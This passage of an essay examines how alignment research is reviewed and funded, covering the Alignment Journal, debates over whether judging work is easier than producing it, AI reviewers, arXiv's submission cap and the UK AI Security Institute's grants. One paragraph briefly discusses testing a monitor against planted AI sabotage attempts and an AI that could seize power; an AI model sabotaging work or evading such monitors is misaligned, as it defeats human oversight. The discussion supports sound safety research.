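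A written conflict-of-interest policy may not be enough. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan, 2023) bases the conclusion in its title on a search of half a million papers from six publishers for editors who handled work by recent collaborators or colleagues at the same institution. A small journal could at least name each paper's editor and disclose any ties between the editor and its authors, so that outsiders could check.

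Funding can also create conflicts of interest. Philanthropic funds pay for the journal's first year. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support. An organiser replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit of company money, but that the journal might consider personal donations from the companies' employees.

### The dispute over having a journal at all

Researchers had argued about such a journal on the Alignment Forum years earlier. Supporters said that conferences placed little value on some of the field's most important theoretical work, and that the best criticism was written in private documents. They said a journal would make that criticism public.

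Opponents thought a new journal would lack prestige, so publishing there would certify nothing and might count against a paper. They also thought it could isolate safety researchers from the rest of machine learning just as the big conferences were becoming friendlier to them. One commenter with several physics publications said the only useful thing a peer reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. Another recommended waiting until the field had more professors at leading universities and until conferences were rejecting a lot of good papers.

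The objection about prestige is weaker now. The editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and one adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026. The objection about isolation still partly holds, although the journal plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields such as economics and statistics.

Readers of the 2026 announcements raised other concerns. One said that much of the theory the journal wants isn't about alignment, since some researchers study systems that would be safe whatever their values. Another asked whether the journal would publish speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions are philosophical. An organiser answered that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. That is probably true, but avoiding that appearance could exclude work on the assumptions that mathematical proofs don't test.

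The Alignment Journal invited its first papers around September and opened to everyone in October. Later that month, its home page showed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. These numbers are too small to show whether paying reviewers works, but even a journal that pays has to find people who are able and willing to check the papers.

### Is judging easier than producing?

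Peer review works best if people can judge a proposal with less effort and skill than it took to produce. Plans to have AI do alignment research depend on this even more, because people would have to decide which of the AI's ideas to trust. Jan Leike defended the assumption that judging is easier in 2022, partly on the grounds that reviewing a paper takes hours while the research takes months. Paul Christiano argued the same year that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development.

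John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees. One of Wentworth's examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the window and so draws warm air into the house from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good ratings. They can judge a product easily only if they know what to look for.

Mathematical proofs are usually easier to check than to find, which supports Leike and Christiano. The halting problem is a counterexample, because it is easy to write a program that halts but can be impossible to tell whether a given program does. A reviewer can often avoid this difficulty by requiring the author to supply a proof. Checking can still be slow, as it was for the researchers who had to confirm Claude Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES.

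Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment work from conceptual work, a difference that explains much of the disagreement. If a team makes an empirical claim, such as that its monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, other researchers can plant some attempts and count how many it catches. Conceptual work includes arguments that an AI trained in a certain way would stay honest even if it could seize power. Nobody can safely give an AI that chance to see what it does, so reviewers can only assess the argument. Carlsmith considers conceptual work much harder to evaluate. He hopes that AI can help with empirical work first, which might then make it safer to rely on AI for conceptual work.

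Leike and Christiano's position is well supported for empirical work, and for proofs whose assumptions everyone accepts. Wentworth's worry applies most to conceptual work, which includes many claims to have solved AI safety. The Alignment Journal's theoretical scope includes much of this work, so some of the papers it covers are among the hardest in the field to judge.

Trials of AI reviewers fit this pattern. According to the Alignment Journal, an experiment at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, without a score, for under $1 per paper. In a survey, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The AI reviewers' largest advantage was in finding technical errors, while the most common complaint was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Models have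 improved greatly since that trial, but a better model doesn't solve the lack of an agreed test for some conceptual claims.

The journal also describes a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) to let AI settle disputes between authors and reviewers. Allen-Zhu and Xu rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing a review, and deciding between two parties who have both set out their arguments. The journal's organisers find the proposal promising for disputes about facts, but less so for disputes about importance, where experts rely on experience they can't easily put into words.

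### Unsolicited claims of a breakthrough

Editors, forum moderators and well-known researchers also receive proposals from strangers who believe they have solved alignment. Chatbots have made such proposals much easier to write and often encourage the author. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* is a 2025 guide on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum. It suggests showing the idea to a fresh AI session without revealing who wrote it and asking for a critical assessment.

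LessWrong's moderators check new users' first posts before they appear. Under a March 2025 policy, people who write with AI should spend at least one minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. At that rate, a 5,000-word theory of alignment takes at least 100 minutes of editing. This can't show whether the theory is right, but authors who follow the policy do some of the checking before asking strangers to.

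Preprint servers face the same surge in submissions on a larger scale. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and Times Higher Education reported that they rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the cap. The cap stops one person from submitting many thin papers a month, but it doesn't limit the total from many people or help identify mistaken claims.

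arXiv's rules also affect the Alignment Journal, which asks authors to post a preprint before they submit. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer-science section has accepted position papers only after peer review elsewhere. An author with a conceptual argument could therefore be unable to post the preprint there before the journal reviews the paper. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that a server refuses.

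Some triage is unavoidable. Suppose one unsolicited claim in 1,000 has merit and a proper review takes ten hours. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 10,000 hours. If a ten-minute check removes 95% of the bad claims and 10% of the good ones, the total falls to about 680 hours, but the good claim has a one-in-ten chance of being rejected. Whether that is fair depends on what the check looks for.

The Alignment Journal plans to have AI screen submissions for specific faults that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a neglected standard objection. Screening by employer or prose style would mostly exclude outsiders. If the system proves accurate, it may automatically return flagged papers with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit once the authors have considered the criticism. This is fairer than a silent rejection because the authors learn what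 to fix, and a mistaken flag delays review rather than preventing it. Editors would also see the result of an AI-text detector, but only as a reason to look more closely.

One reader suggested making authors stake money on their submissions. An organiser worried about how universities would react, and pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fee of about $700 and still hasn't been overwhelmed with submissions. Small administrative rules can also keep people out. Authors without an institutional email address can wait up to two weeks for an account on the system that Algorithmic Learning Theory uses, so an independent researcher who registers a few days before the deadline may miss it.

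### How one funder chooses

Grant panels judge proposals at an earlier stage. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering £50,000 to £1 million per project and computing power to some teams. It published an agenda of open problems in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science and invited proposals to work on them. This makes triage easier, because a panel can ask whether a plan would make progress on a stated problem instead of whether it would solve alignment. In February 2026 the institute announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the contributors.

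A panel can reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. It therefore makes sense for the institute to spread money over 60 projects, and doing so means it isn't vouching for any one of them. A panel also can't check a proof that hasn't been written yet. The institute's separate Challenge Fund helped pay for Nayebi's work on corrigibility, and people could find the gaps in the many-round theorems only by reading the finished proofs.

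The people who fund, review and propose this work also overlap. Yoshua Bengio has advised the Alignment Project while developing Scientist AI, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now advises the Alignment Journal. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field and is not a sign of bad faith. But if a proposal wins a grant and is then published in a journal, both approvals may come from people who share the same assumptions.
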